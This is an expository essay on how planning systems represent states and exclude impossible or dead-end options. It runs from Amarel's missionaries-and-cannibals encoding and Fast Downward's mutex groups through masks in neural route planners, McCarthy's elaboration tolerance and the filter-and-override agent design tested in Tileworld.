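The most literal description of a state says whether each person is on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat, and which bank the boat is at. With at most two people aboard, there are 992 such states. Amarel first wanted to treat a whole crossing as one action, so that no state would have anyone sitting in the boat. A program that does this checks only the banks, so he had to show that it would not miss a murder on the water:

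*If both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe during it.*

Suppose there are *N* missionaries and *N* cannibals. *M* missionaries and *C* cannibals are on the left bank before the boat leaves for the right, and *M*′ and *C*′ remain there afterwards. The boat carries *M* − *M*′ missionaries and *C* − *C*′ cannibals. If it carries no missionaries, it is safe. If it carries at least one, the left bank had a missionary before the crossing, and because that bank was safe, *M* ≥ *C*. After the crossing, the right bank has a missionary and is also safe, so *N* − *M*′ ≥ *N* − *C*′, which means *M*′ ≤ *C*′. Therefore *M* − *M*′ ≥ *C* − *C*′, so the cannibals in the boat do not outnumber the missionaries. Swapping the banks proves the same for the return trip.

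The program can now drop its test for whether missionaries are outnumbered in the boat. The original puzzle never needed this test, since a boat for two cannot hold a missionary and two cannibals. The theorem matters for versions with bigger boats, but it requires equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Suppose instead there are four missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for three. Three of each are on the left bank with the boat, and the fourth missionary is on the right. One missionary and two cannibals then cross, leaving two missionaries and one cannibal on the left and two of each on the right. A program without the boat test would allow this crossing because both banks are safe before and after it, even though the missionary in the boat is outnumbered.

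Between crossings, the six people and the boat are each on one of two banks, which makes 2⁷ = 128 states. Amarel then replaced the names with counts, writing each state as (*M*, *C*, *B*), where *M* and *C* are the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank and *B* is 1 if the boat is there and 0 otherwise. The start is (3, 3, 1), the goal is (0, 0, 0), and there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. John McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) gives the same two totals, and McCarthy had no doubt that the first person to program the puzzle already used counts. Counts are sufficient here because the rules treat all missionaries alike and all cannibals alike, which would not be true if, for example, only one of the cannibals could row.

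### A notation for the safe states

The left bank is safe if *M* = 0 or *M* ≥ *C*. The right bank is safe if *M* = *N* or *M* ≤ *C*. Both are safe exactly when

*M* = 0, *M* = *N* or *M* = *C*.

With three of each, this allows four combinations with no missionaries on the left, four with all three, and two more with one of each or two of each. The boat can be on either bank, so 20 of the 32 states are safe.

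Only 16 of these are reachable from the start. In two of the other four, the boat is on an empty bank, where nobody could have rowed it. In the remaining two, all the missionaries are on one bank with the boat and all the cannibals are on the other. The boat must have just brought one or two missionaries from a bank where the three cannibals outnumbered them.

On a grid with *M* and *C* as its axes, the safe combinations form a Z. The two bars are *M* = *N* and *M* = 0, and the diagonal is *M* = *C*. Amarel used the Z as a map for finding solutions, but it can also supply a notation. Numbering the ten combinations along the Z gives each one a digit:

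| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missionaries on the left | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannibals on the left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A state is now written as a digit and a letter for the boat's bank. The start is 3L and the goal is 6R. This notation has 20 expressions, one for each safe state, so it cannot express an unsafe one. The reduction grows with the size of the puzzle. With 100 missionaries and 100 cannibals, the counts can express 20,402 states, while the Z can express only 602.

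Amarel's own rules for moving still subtract a boatload from the numbers on the left bank, or add one, and then test whether the new numbers are safe before permitting the crossing. A search through all 16 reachable states tries 54 boatloads this way and rejects 20 of them.

Switching to digits does not remove the checking by itself, because the program must still work out which digits a crossing connects. It could convert a digit to counts, subtract a boatload and look up the digit for the result. But some results have no digit, and checking for this repeats the old safety test. It could instead try each digit as a destination, which makes the safety test unnecessary, but it would then have to test whether one boatload accounts for the difference. The designer can avoid both tests by listing the 17 possible crossings in advance, each usable in both directions.

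### The sixth crossing

The shortest solutions take eleven crossings. One of them passes through the states 3L, 1R, 2L, 0R, 1L, 5R, 4L, 8R, 9L, 7R, 8L, 6R. After the fifth crossing, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the right bank. The sixth crossing takes one of each back. The only other safe move, returning the two missionaries, would undo the fifth crossing.

Amarel remarks that people get stuck at this point because they tend not to consider moves that look like a step backwards. A program that tries every move does not get stuck here. Every solution includes this crossing, so a designer who banned return trips with two passengers as wasteful would make the puzzle unsolvable.

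The Z shows why the move is necessary. The number of missionaries on the left must fall from three to zero, but the boat carries at most two people, so the solution has to stop on the diagonal, where the numbers of missionaries and cannibals are equal. Someone must then bring the boat back, and the numbers stay equal only if one missionary and one cannibal return together. Amarel reports, from general experience rather than an experiment, that people solved the puzzle much more easily as a path on the grid.

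The same reasoning applies to other sizes. A boat for *k* people can lower the number of missionaries on the left from *N* to *N* − *k*. Returning one of each raises it to *N* − *k* + 1, and the next crossing can reach zero if that number is no more than *k*. So this method works when *k* is at least (*N* + 1)/2. Five of each cannot cross in a boat for two, and the diagram shows why without a search. A boat for four or more works for any *N*, because it can repeatedly take two of each across and bring one of each back.

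Amarel went further in two other versions. One halves the search depth because a solution run backwards, with the banks swapped, is also a solution. The other treats a whole slide along a bar or the diagonal as one move and keeps only the points where these slides begin and end. This leaves at most 5 + *k* states, however many people there are. In one example, nine missionaries and a cannibal on the left must change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat that holds four. The program compares only three routes, with 15, 21 and 27 crossings.

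Amarel thought the machines of his time might derive the three conditions that define the Z, but he pointed out that this meant finding a theorem rather than proving one already stated.

### Finding the exclusions automatically

*Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (Helmert, 2009) describes the translator in Fast Downward, Helmert's planning system. The translator finds one useful kind of theorem. Its input is a problem written in PDDL, the standard planning language, which describes the world as a list of true-or-false facts.

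Helmert's example has two parcels, three cars and a train, in two cities with seven locations in total. Each parcel can be at any of the seven locations or in any of the four vehicles, which makes 11 facts per parcel. Two cars can each be at four places, the third car at three and the train at two. That makes 35 facts in all and 2³⁵ expressible states, about 34 billion. Only 11,616 of these states are reachable, and in the rest something is in several places at once or nowhere.

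The translator looks for groups of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. It starts with a guess, for example that the number of places where an object is located never goes up, and checks it against each kind of action. Driving passes because the car gains one location and loses another. Unloading fails because the parcel gains a location without losing one. But unloading also makes it false that the parcel is in the vehicle, so the translator adds the number of vehicles an object is in to the count, and no action increases this total.

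A total that never goes up could still start at two or three, so the translator also checks the initial state. The first parcel starts at one location and in no vehicle, so its total starts at one and can never exceed one. At most one of its 11 facts can therefore be true at a time. Planning researchers call such a set of mutually exclusive facts a mutex group. The check is conservative and can miss a valid group. For example, it rejects a guess if some action adds two of the counted facts at once, even if that action always removes two others.

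The translator then replaces each group with a single variable whose value indicates which fact is true. The delivery problem needs six variables, one for each parcel and vehicle, and they can express 11 × 11 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 11,616 states, which are exactly the reachable ones. Poole and Mackworth's model of the robot Rob already uses a variable of this kind for Rob's location, with four possible values. With a separate true-or-false fact for each place, the model would have 256 states instead of 64.

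The match is worse in the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. With four blocks there are 29 facts, including a few impossible ones such as a block being on top of itself, so a list of facts can express about 537 million states. The translator's encoding can express 76,832, of which only 125 can occur. It still allows states in which block A is on both B and C.

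The translator finds that A can be on only one thing, but it cannot use every group it finds, because the groups overlap. "A is on B" belongs both to the group about what A is on and to the group about what is on B. The translator picks the largest group, removes its facts from the others and repeats. Here it keeps the groups about what is on each block, which removes every fact about A being on another block from the group about what A is on. It also adds a "none of these" value to each variable, since a group may have no true fact, although in the blocks world this value is impossible.

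### Which planners gain

Helmert points out that many planners would never have visited the states removed in going from 34 billion to 11,616. A forward-search planner starts at the initial state and applies valid actions, so every state it produces is reachable. In the delivery problem it can visit at most 11,616 states with either encoding, and Helmert sees no obvious advantage for such a planner. Alcázar and Torralba (2015), in *A Reminder about the Importance of Computing and Exploiting Invariants in Planning*, explain more generally that a forward search cannot produce a state that breaks a rule derived by reasoning forward from the start.

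In the delivery problem, the actions themselves keep a parcel from being in two places. The rules of the cannibal puzzle forbid its bad states, but the boat moves can still reach them. For example, two missionaries can row away and leave the third with three cannibals. A forward search can therefore enter an unsafe state unless a test or the notation prevents it.

The new encoding may still help a forward planner in other ways, such as by saving memory. The planner has to store the states it has visited, and one bit for each of the 35 facts takes 35 bits per state. Packing the six variables together takes 15 bits, using a method that Joergensen, Drexler and Seipp (2025) describe in *Dynamic Tree Databases in Automated Planning*.

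Alcázar and Torralba also improved forward search by using such rules to simplify problems in advance. They derived rules both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, and deleted facts and actions that could not be part of any solution. An unguided forward search then solved 574 of 1,396 test problems, up from 533. These problems were already in Fast Downward's encoding, so the gain came from the further deletions.

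The encoding matters more to planners that do not build states by applying one action after another. Some translate the planning problem into logical conditions for a SAT solver. The conditions contain a separate copy of each fact for every moment in the plan, and the solver can set these to true or false in any order. Without further rules, it may put a parcel at both A and B at the same moment and continue for some time before it reaches a contradiction.

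Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, compared three ways of writing these conditions on 882 problems. With a true-or-false variable for every fact, their planner found shortest plans for 293 problems. Using mutex groups, which keep a variable for each possible value but add a condition that forbids two from being true together, raised this to 386. Writing the value as a binary number, which cannot represent two values at once, raised it to 402.

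The binary version comes closest to excluding bad states by construction, but it can still express some impossible values. Eleven values need four binary digits, which can express 16 numbers, so extra conditions must rule out the five unused ones. Part of the improvement comes from the grouped versions' smaller formulas. The problems came from domains where writing out every fact and action takes a lot of computing resources, which favours compact encodings. Grouping did not always help. On 40 blocks-world problems, the planner solved 21 with separate facts, 15 with the first grouped version and all 40 with the binary one.

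The compact encoding also helps planners that use abstraction, which solve a simplified problem first and store the results in a table to guide the search on the full problem. A table for the two parcels alone needs 121 entries if each parcel has one variable, but about 4.2 million if it has an entry for every expressible combination of 22 separate facts. Helmert reports that one such method was several orders of magnitude slower without the compact encoding. Other planners represent large sets of states as decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on the value of one variable at a time. The compact encoding gives these planners fewer variables and keeps related facts together, and Helmert describes their performance without it as prohibitively bad.

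Fast Downward itself searches forward, but it still depends on the encoding because it chooses which state to explore next by estimating the distance to the goal from a map of how the variables affect one another. With six variables the map is simple, since each parcel depends on the four vehicles and the vehicles depend on nothing else. With 35 separate facts the dependencies are tangled, and Helmert found that the estimates were no longer competitive. So the forward search may gain nothing from an encoding that excludes bad states, even though the distance estimates in the same planner need it.

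The translator is still in use. Filipe and Behnke write that its way of choosing groups has been the standard for at least 15 years. *FONDANT* (2026) presents a planner for actions with uncertain outcomes. This planner also takes its encoding from Fast Downward, then searches for more pairs of facts that can never both be true.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) applies the groups outside planning, to help a robot estimate the state of its surroundings from perception. Impossible states are a practical problem here because a perception system can mistakenly report an object in two places. A complete group requires an object to be either at one place on the table or in the gripper, but the translator's final encoding gives the gripper its own variable. That encoding therefore allows a cup to be on the table and in the gripper at once, which only the complete,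 overlapping groups rule out.

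## Dead ends and the cost of exclusion

A planner that never enters an impossible or forbidden state can still reach a dead end, a state where all its actions so far were valid but it cannot complete any feasible plan. One example is a chessboard with seven safely placed queens and no safe square for the eighth.

Delivery schedules have the same problem. Suppose a van leaves its depot at 9:00 with parcels for a café, a pharmacy and a school, and every trip takes 20 minutes. The café accepts deliveries until 9:30, the pharmacy until 9:45 and the school until 11:00. The van can reach any of them by 9:20, so a planner that checks only the next stop permits all three as the first stop. But if the van goes to the school first, it cannot reach the café until 9:40, ten minutes after the deadline. Starting at the pharmacy fails for the same reason. The only feasible route is café, pharmacy, school.

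The planner could look one stop further ahead by checking, before it offers a stop, that the van could drive from there directly to each remaining customer in time. This removes the school and the pharmacy from the first list. Suppose instead that the café and the pharmacy both close at 9:50. After going to the school, the van can still reach either of them by 9:40, so the check permits the school. But the van can't reach both in time, because it would get to the second at 10:00. Looking two stops ahead catches this mistake, but in larger problems a dead end can appear many more stops later.

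Dead ends matter less in some problems. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, point out that a company with several vans can send another one to a customer the first van would miss. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) divides planning problems into four classes. In the easiest, the planner can undo every action. In the next, some actions are irreversible but do no harm. The third class has dead ends, but the planner's estimate of the distance to the goal detects all of them. In the fourth, the estimate can miss a dead end, so a search can enter it undetected.

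A search that reaches a dead end may waste a lot of time there. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box stuck in the wrong corner can never leave it. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) shows an ordinary search continuing from such a position, because all its moves are valid, until another branch has a better estimate.

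### Why exact exclusion is hard

A generator that never leads into a dead end would list, at each point, exactly the next steps from which a feasible plan is still possible. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls this list the potential set. A planner could pick any step from each list and never have to backtrack. If the generator produced each list quickly, one could also quickly find out whether a problem has any feasible plan by checking whether the first list is empty.

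Savelsbergh proved in *Local search in routing problems with time windows* that this question is NP-complete for a single van with time windows. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a solution. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as any other in NP, so a quick method for one would give a quick method for all of them. A fast, exact generator for delivery routes therefore cannot exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

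Savelsbergh's proof turns a number puzzle into a routing problem. In a small version, a repairer has six jobs, which take 26, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 39 minutes. The repairer must be free for a brief call at exactly minute 100 and must finish everything by minute 200. The jobs add up to 200 minutes, so the repairer has no time to spare and must split them into two groups of exactly 100. This works with 26, 35 and 39 in one group and 30, 33 and 37 in the other. With more jobs and more calls, this becomes a number puzzle that was already known to be NP-complete.

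The example also shows that a dead end can be hard to notice. A repairer who starts with the 26-minute and 30-minute jobs can no longer finish every job on time, because no remaining job takes 44 minutes. But no job is late until the last one, which cannot end before minute 205.

The connection works in both directions. A programmer with a quick method for deciding whether a feasible route exists could use it to build the exact generator. For each possible next stop, the generator would check whether the van could complete the route from there. For 50 customers this takes 50 checks at the first stop, 49 at the second and so on, or 1,275 in total. Excluding dead ends is therefore about as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, because the work moves from the search into the generator.

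A less thorough generator has the same difficulty. Even if it leaves out most of the good steps, an empty first list still means that no feasible plan exists, provided the generator offers at least one good step whenever there is such a plan. Generate-and-test has to solve the same hard problem by searching, so the argument does not favour it.

*The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner whose fast hill-climbing search always succeeds if a problem has no dead ends. Deciding whether a problem has any is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. However, a solvable problem has no dead ends if the planner can undo every action, and many standard test problems pass a check of this kind.

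### Easy cases, preparation and approximation

NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and many special cases are easier. Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Special Cases of Traveling Salesman and Repairman Problems with Time Windows*, considers customers along a straight road who have deadlines but no opening times. If deliveries take no time, the van serves each customer the first time it passes, so the customers it has served always form an unbroken stretch of road with the van at one end. For 50 customers there are at most about 1,300 such situations, which a computer can easily work through. Adding opening times makes the problem NP-complete again, because the van may pass a customer too early and have to come back. Tsitsiklis also shows that the problem stays manageable on any map if only a few customers' windows are open at once.

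Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) describes when the structure of the constraints guarantees that a search never has to go back. Take the earlier example in which A must be smaller than B and B smaller than C, with values from 1 to 4. A program that starts with A = 1 and B = 4 has no value left for C. It can prevent this by first deleting every value that has no compatible value in a linked variable. B cannot be 1 or 4, so it must be 2 or 3, which leaves 1 or 2 for A and 3 or 4 for C. The program can then choose the values in order, checking each only against the one before, and will always reach a solution. This works because each variable shares a constraint with at most one earlier variable, a structure that Freuder calls width 1. Greater widths require checking larger groups of variables in advance, which soon takes a lot of computation.

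If the rules stay the same while the problems change, a designer can also do much of the computation once, by translating the rules into a form that can be queried quickly. This is called knowledge compilation. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares such forms by how compact they are and which operations they make fast. It is difficult to have both compactness and speed. Most questions are easy to answer from a complete list of solutions, but that list can be enormous. A short list of rules takes little space but may take a very long time to solve.

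Decision diagrams lie between these extremes. A diagram for the rule that no two queens share a column chooses one column for each row. If it has no branches that lead to dead ends, a planner that follows it always reaches a solution. But the diagram needs a separate node for each set of columns already in use, which makes 256 nodes for eight queens and over a quadrillion for fifty.

Some rules probably have no compact form that gives quick answers, however long the preparation takes. Suppose a rulebook contains every possible condition on three of 50 true-or-false variables, 156,800 in all, and each condition can be switched on or off. Any problem made of these conditions is then a setting of the switches, so a compiled rulebook that could quickly determine whether each setting had a solution would solve all these problems. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, such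 a compiled rulebook must become impractically large as the number of variables grows. Cadoli and colleagues developed a theory of such limits in *Preprocessing of Intractable Problems* (2002).

The remaining option is an approximate list, which can exclude too little or too much. *Deep Learning–Accelerated Multi-Start Large Neighborhood Search for Real-time Freight Bundling* (2025) concerns trucks that collect and deliver shipments on routes of limited length. Whether a truck can accept another pickup depends on the length of the shortest route through all its remaining stops, and finding that route is NP-hard. The system instead calculates a lower bound on that length. If the limit is 500 kilometres and the lower bound is 520, the system can safely exclude the pickup. If the lower bound is 480, the system allows the pickup, even though the shortest route might be 510.

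*The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains that the distance estimate in Helmert's planner Fast Downward can be infinite for a state from which the goal is reachable. This is rare, so the planner treats every state with an infinite estimate as a dead end. If it runs out of states to explore, it checks the excluded states again with a method that never rejects a solvable state. If this check doesn't confirm that all of them are dead ends, the planner restarts with a different estimate. A wrong exclusion can therefore waste time, and perhaps lead to a worse plan, but it does not make the planner report a solvable problem as unsolvable.

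### When exclusion pays for itself

Suppose a share *p* of random candidates is feasible, and each candidate costs *g* to generate and *t* to test. If the candidates are independent, generate-and-test goes through 1/*p* of them on average before it finds a feasible one, at a cost of

(*g* + *t*)/*p*.

A sound generator needs only one candidate and no test, so it is the better choice if producing that candidate takes less computation than (*g* + *t*)/*p*.

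Exclusion is much faster than generating and testing when the rule is that no two queens may share a column. On a 20 × 20 board with one queen in each row, only about one random list of columns in 43 million has no repeats. Shuffling the numbers from 1 to 20 always gives a list without repeats, and takes about as much computation as generating one random list.

For a delivery round with 20 customers, a planner could either exclude infeasible actions or generate routes and test them. To exclude them, it can compute an exact mask from the latest time at which the van could still finish the round, for each location and each set of remaining customers. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) describes a more general exact method, for actions with uncertain outcomes. The method repeatedly removes actions that might lead to a known dead end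 and marks as a dead end any state that no longer has a path to the goal. But such methods have to go through all the states. For the 20 customers, computing the table of latest times takes about 100 million calculations, while testing one random route takes 20, one for each arrival time.

If one route in ten is feasible, generate-and-test needs about 200 calculations, far fewer than the roughly 100 million the exact mask needs. The two methods need about the same number when one route in five million is feasible. At one in 100 million, generate-and-test needs about two billion, 20 times as many as the mask. The mask becomes worthwhile sooner if the planner compares many routes for the same customers, because it computes the table only once. With 50 customers, however, the table would take about 690 quadrillion calculations.

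### Learned route planners

Designers of neural networks that plan routes face this choice. Such a network builds a route one stop at a time by giving each customer a probability of being visited next, and a mask sets the probability of excluded customers to zero. The usual mask excludes customers the van has already visited and those it could not reach in time by going directly to them. When time windows are tight, this mask still allows many dead ends.

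During training, Bi and colleagues penalized each route for its total lateness and number of late stops. They also extended the mask with the check described for the café and the school, which looks one stop further ahead. They then generated eight routes for each of 10,000 test problems. The last column of the table shows the time needed to obtain 80,000 feasible routes, calculated as the running time divided by the share of routes that were feasible.

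| Test problems | Extra look-ahead | Running time | Infeasible routes | Time for 80,000 feasible routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 customers, medium difficulty | None | 13 seconds | 14.92% | 15 seconds |
| 50 customers, medium difficulty | One stop | 15 seconds | 4.53% | 16 seconds |
| 50 customers, medium difficulty | Two stops | 4.2 minutes | 2.90% | 4.3 minutes |
| 100 customers, hard | None | 21 seconds | 100% | No feasible routes |
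| 100 customers, hard | One stop | 48 seconds | 31.49% | 70 seconds |
| 100 customers, hard | Two stops | 35 minutes | 26.87% | 48 minutes |

On the medium problems, looking one stop ahead takes about the same computation per feasible route as not looking ahead, because the network already produces mostly feasible routes on its own. On the hard problems, looking one stop ahead is essential. Looking two stops ahead takes at least 16 times as much computation per feasible route on both the medium and hard problems.

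The calculation wrongly assumes that failures are independent. If each attempt at a hard problem had a 31.49% chance of failing regardless of the others, all eight attempts would fail for about one problem in 10,000, but they all failed for 16.27% of the problems. On those problems *p* is presumably close to zero, so repeating the attempt helps little. The eight attempts were also fairly similar, because the network worked on rotated and mirrored versions of the same map.

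Bi and colleagues also trained a second part of the network to predict the result of the look-ahead, so that they did not have to compute it at every training step. Here the rule is known and only its consequences are slow to compute, whereas other planners have to learn a mask for rules they are not given. For 100 customers, training was 5.8 times faster than with the computed look-ahead. The share of hard problems for which the planner found no feasible route also fell, from 16.27% to 6.48%. But the planner still needed the look-ahead during testing, as the share rose to 63.29% without it.

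Networks trained with a look-ahead seem to come to depend on it. On the medium problems with 50 customers, the network trained with the computed look-ahead produced infeasible routes 76.92% of the time when run without it, compared with 14.92% for the network trained only with penalties.

LMask, a system by Li and colleagues, uses the same one-stop check but lets the planner go back. Its list of next stops always contains the whole potential set, but may also contain stops that lead to dead ends. When the list is empty, the planner returns to the previous stop and removes the choice that led to the empty list. With no limit on the number of returns, the planner produces only feasible routes and has some chance of producing each of them, so it is sound and complete. But this can take a very long time on hard problems, so Li and colleagues set a limit. After reaching the limit, if the list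 is empty, the planner may choose any unvisited customer instead of going back, even if the van will be late.

The limit rarely mattered in their tests. On 10,000 hard problems with 100 customers, LMask took 18 seconds and produced no infeasible routes. Bi and colleagues' two planners took about half a minute each and found no feasible route for 16.68% and 6.60% of the same problems. PyVRP, a conventional solver, failed on 0.01% but took 4.3 hours. Going back was not enough by itself, since two simple planners that could also go back but had no neural network to guide them solved none of the hard problems with 100 customers.

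*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Construct-and-Refine, a system that relies on repair instead. One part of the network builds complete routes that may be late, and another improves them in up to 20 steps. On another set of tightly constrained problems, the version that also uses the one-stop look-ahead failed on 0.00% of those with 50 customers and 0.02% of those with 100. The 2024 planner with the computed look-ahead failed on 1.87% and 4.47%, even with ten sampled routes per problem. The researchers had to train the two parts together. When they trained a repair network for a route builder that was already fully trained, the system still found no feasible route for 2.59% of the 50-customer problems.

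The same researchers found that a mask can make learning harder even when it takes little computation. In a problem that combined time windows with limits on load and route length, strict masks hid more than 60% of the stops. On problems with 100 customers, a network trained with these masks produced routes 7.0% longer than those from OR-Tools, a conventional solver. When the researchers removed the masks and penalized violations during training, the network's routes were 1.6% shorter than those from OR-Tools, and it still found a feasible route for every problem.

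A mask can also discourage an action without excluding it. *JAMPR+/L2D* (2026) describes a route planner that learns a separate set of weights between 0 and 1 for each type of constraint. It multiplies the probability of each stop by the weights for the constraints that apply. A weight of 0 excludes the stop, but a weight of 0.01 only makes it unlikely, much as a penalty would.

The newest planners may have very low failure rates partly because the test problems are easy. *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Soulignac, 2025) presents a simple exact program that finds the route with the earliest finish. On a laptop, it solved each of the classical test problems with 50 or more customers in less than ten seconds. Many of these problems come from a procedure that picks a route first and then sets a narrow time window around each arrival, so a feasible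 route always exists. Soulignac notes that Bi and colleagues in 2024, and Li and colleagues, used similar procedures to create their training problems. But with the widest windows, the program ran out of memory on every problem with 30 or 40 customers, although other exact methods solved some of them.

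## When useful options are excluded

Fast Downward can recheck the states it has set aside because its encoding still contains them. If an encoding cannot express a plan, the planner has nothing to recheck. It may find another plan, and its output then looks normal. Otherwise it reports that the problem has no solution, as it would if no plan existed.

### The bridge

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper, John McCarthy imagines giving the river puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing on a bridge. McCarthy objects that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When McCarthy bans bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When McCarthy gives the standard solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars.

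McCarthy calls this person a dunce but concedes the logical point. Amarel's encoding by counts does not follow from the text of the puzzle, because it assumes, without saying so, that there is no other way across and that nothing is wrong with the boat. The second assumption illustrates the qualification problem, which is that the success of an action in the real world depends on more conditions than anyone could list.

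With three missionaries and three cannibals, leaving out a bridge only makes the plan longer. The boat needs eleven crossings, whereas a bridge wide enough for two needs three, with one missionary and one cannibal walking over each time. With four of each, a search using the counts reaches 11 states without finding the goal and reports that the puzzle is unsolvable. That is correct for a boat that holds two. If there is a bridge, all eight people can cross in four trips, but a planner that leaves it out will still report that the puzzle is unsolvable.

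McCarthy proposes a rule of reasoning called circumscription, which assumes that the only relevant things that exist are those that the known facts require. A reader who applies it concludes that there is no bridge, but withdraws that conclusion on hearing of one. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. The reader also knows from common sense that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and can use circumscription to conclude that nothing does.

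Circumscription and the encoding by counts both exclude the bridge, but circumscription keeps the original facts, so adding a new fact can make the bridge an option again. McCarthy thinks that people solving a puzzle can treat circumscription's results as certain, but that someone at a real river should treat them as a guess.

### Elaboration tolerance

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defines the term as the ability to accept new facts about a subject without starting again. He lists 20 variations on the river puzzle, most of which take only a sentence or two to explain to a person. He judges that the encoding by counts has very little elaboration tolerance, largely because it fixes the set of states in advance. The table shows what a designer would have to change for six of the variations.

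| Variation | What has to change in the encoding | Effect on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Four missionaries and four cannibals | The number 3, wherever it stands for the size of a group | Unsolvable |
| The boat holds three | The list of permitted boatloads | Solvable, even with five of each |
| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row | The description of a state | Still solvable |
| Each bank has one oar, and a boat with two people needs both | The description of a state and the rule for crossing | Solvable in 13 crossings |
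| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him | The description of a state and the way of counting the right bank | The old solution still works |
| There is a bridge | The moves, all of which take the boat across | Any number can cross |

When the state is represented by counts, the designer can allow for a bigger group or a bigger boat by editing some numbers. Even then, it is easy to exclude too much. McCarthy first wrote that a boat for three could take four missionaries and four cannibals across but not five of each, and corrected this in 2003 after Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can cross. A planner with the original claim built in would have rejected a solvable problem.

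If only some people can row, the counts are no longer enough, because the possible crossings depend on which bank each rower is on. Recording the two rowers separately from the other four people raises the number of expressible states from 32 to 72, and the designer must rewrite every rule that mentions a state.

Converting a cannibal causes a different problem, because the encoding calculates the number of missionaries on the right bank by subtracting the number on the left from three. McCarthy points out that this assumes the number of missionaries never changes, but after a conversion there are four. He adds that a logical language that treats missionaries and cannibals as two fixed types would build in the same limit. Programmers who make illegal states unrepresentable use types this way, so they also have to judge correctly which states can never occur.

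Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, set out to handle 19 of McCarthy's variations in a more flexible logic. They group a problem's objects into classes, as many programming languages do, so that a designer can add a class or replace one of its rules without changing the rest. This makes it easier to add an option such as a bridge, but someone still has to know that the option exists.

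### Filters with an override

An agent may also leave out options on purpose because it doesn't have time to consider them all. Bratman, Israel and Pollack propose in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that an agent's existing plans should determine which options it considers. An agent that plans to attend a meeting this afternoon can work out how to get there and ignore everything else it might do at that time.

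In this design, one component proposes ways of filling in the unfinished parts of the agent's plans, and another proposes options when something in the environment changes. A filter then checks whether each option is compatible with the existing plans. The agent weighs the compatible options against each other and adds the one it chooses to its plans. The check must take much less computation than this deliberation for the filter to be worth using. A check that uses so little computation may be "leaky", letting incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking compatible ones.

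A second mechanism, the override, runs alongside the filter and checks for signs that an option is important. If an incompatible option shows one of these signs, the agent considers it anyway and reopens the intention it conflicts with. The agent may still keep its original plan.

Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to replace one it believes has burnt out, but finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning up the contrast is incompatible with the plan to replace the tube, so the filter would block it, but the override lets it through because tubes are expensive. Rosie then changes its plan.

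On another job, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. The spare does not trigger the override, so the robot installs the tube it brought, even though the spare is slightly better. Bratman and colleagues count this as a mistake only if the improvement would have been worth the effort of comparing the tubes.

An override can't avoid all mistakes. Making it react to fewer things reduces the time the agent wastes on options it then rejects, but causes the agent to miss more good ones. If an override could pick out exactly the options worth switching to, the agent could adopt whatever it let through without deliberating.

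Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override if it notices that it is wasting time or missing opportunities. Wasted time is much easier to notice. An agent that deliberates and then keeps its plan knows how long it deliberated, but it doesn't learn the value of options it never considers. An agent that adjusts its override from experience could therefore become too committed to its plans, unless it sometimes considers blocked options as a check.

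### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990 to test this design. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while objects appear and disappear. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how they implemented the override. While the agent is working on one hole, it considers another only if

score of the other hole − score of the current hole > *v*,

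where *v* is a number that the researchers choose. With a very low *v*, the agent considers every new hole.

The fuller of their two methods of deliberation also accounts for distance. For a hole that needs one tile, it divides the score by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the tile's distance from the hole. Suppose *v* is 10 and the current hole is worth 60 points, is 10 steps away, and has a tile 5 steps from it. Its value is 60/(10 + 10) = 3. If a hole worth 80 points appears 30 steps away, also with a tile 5 steps from it, the override lets it through, but its value is 80/(30 + 10) = 2, so the agent keeps its plan. If a hole worth 65 points appears 2 steps away, with a tile 1 step from it, its value is 65/(2 + 2) = 16.25, more than five times that of the current hole. The agent never considers it because the scores differ by only 5, which is less than *v*.

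In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version of Tileworld and replaced the override with a fixed schedule for reconsidering plans. Their "cautious" agents reconsidered at every clock tick, and their "bold" agents only after finishing a plan. According to Cariani, the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

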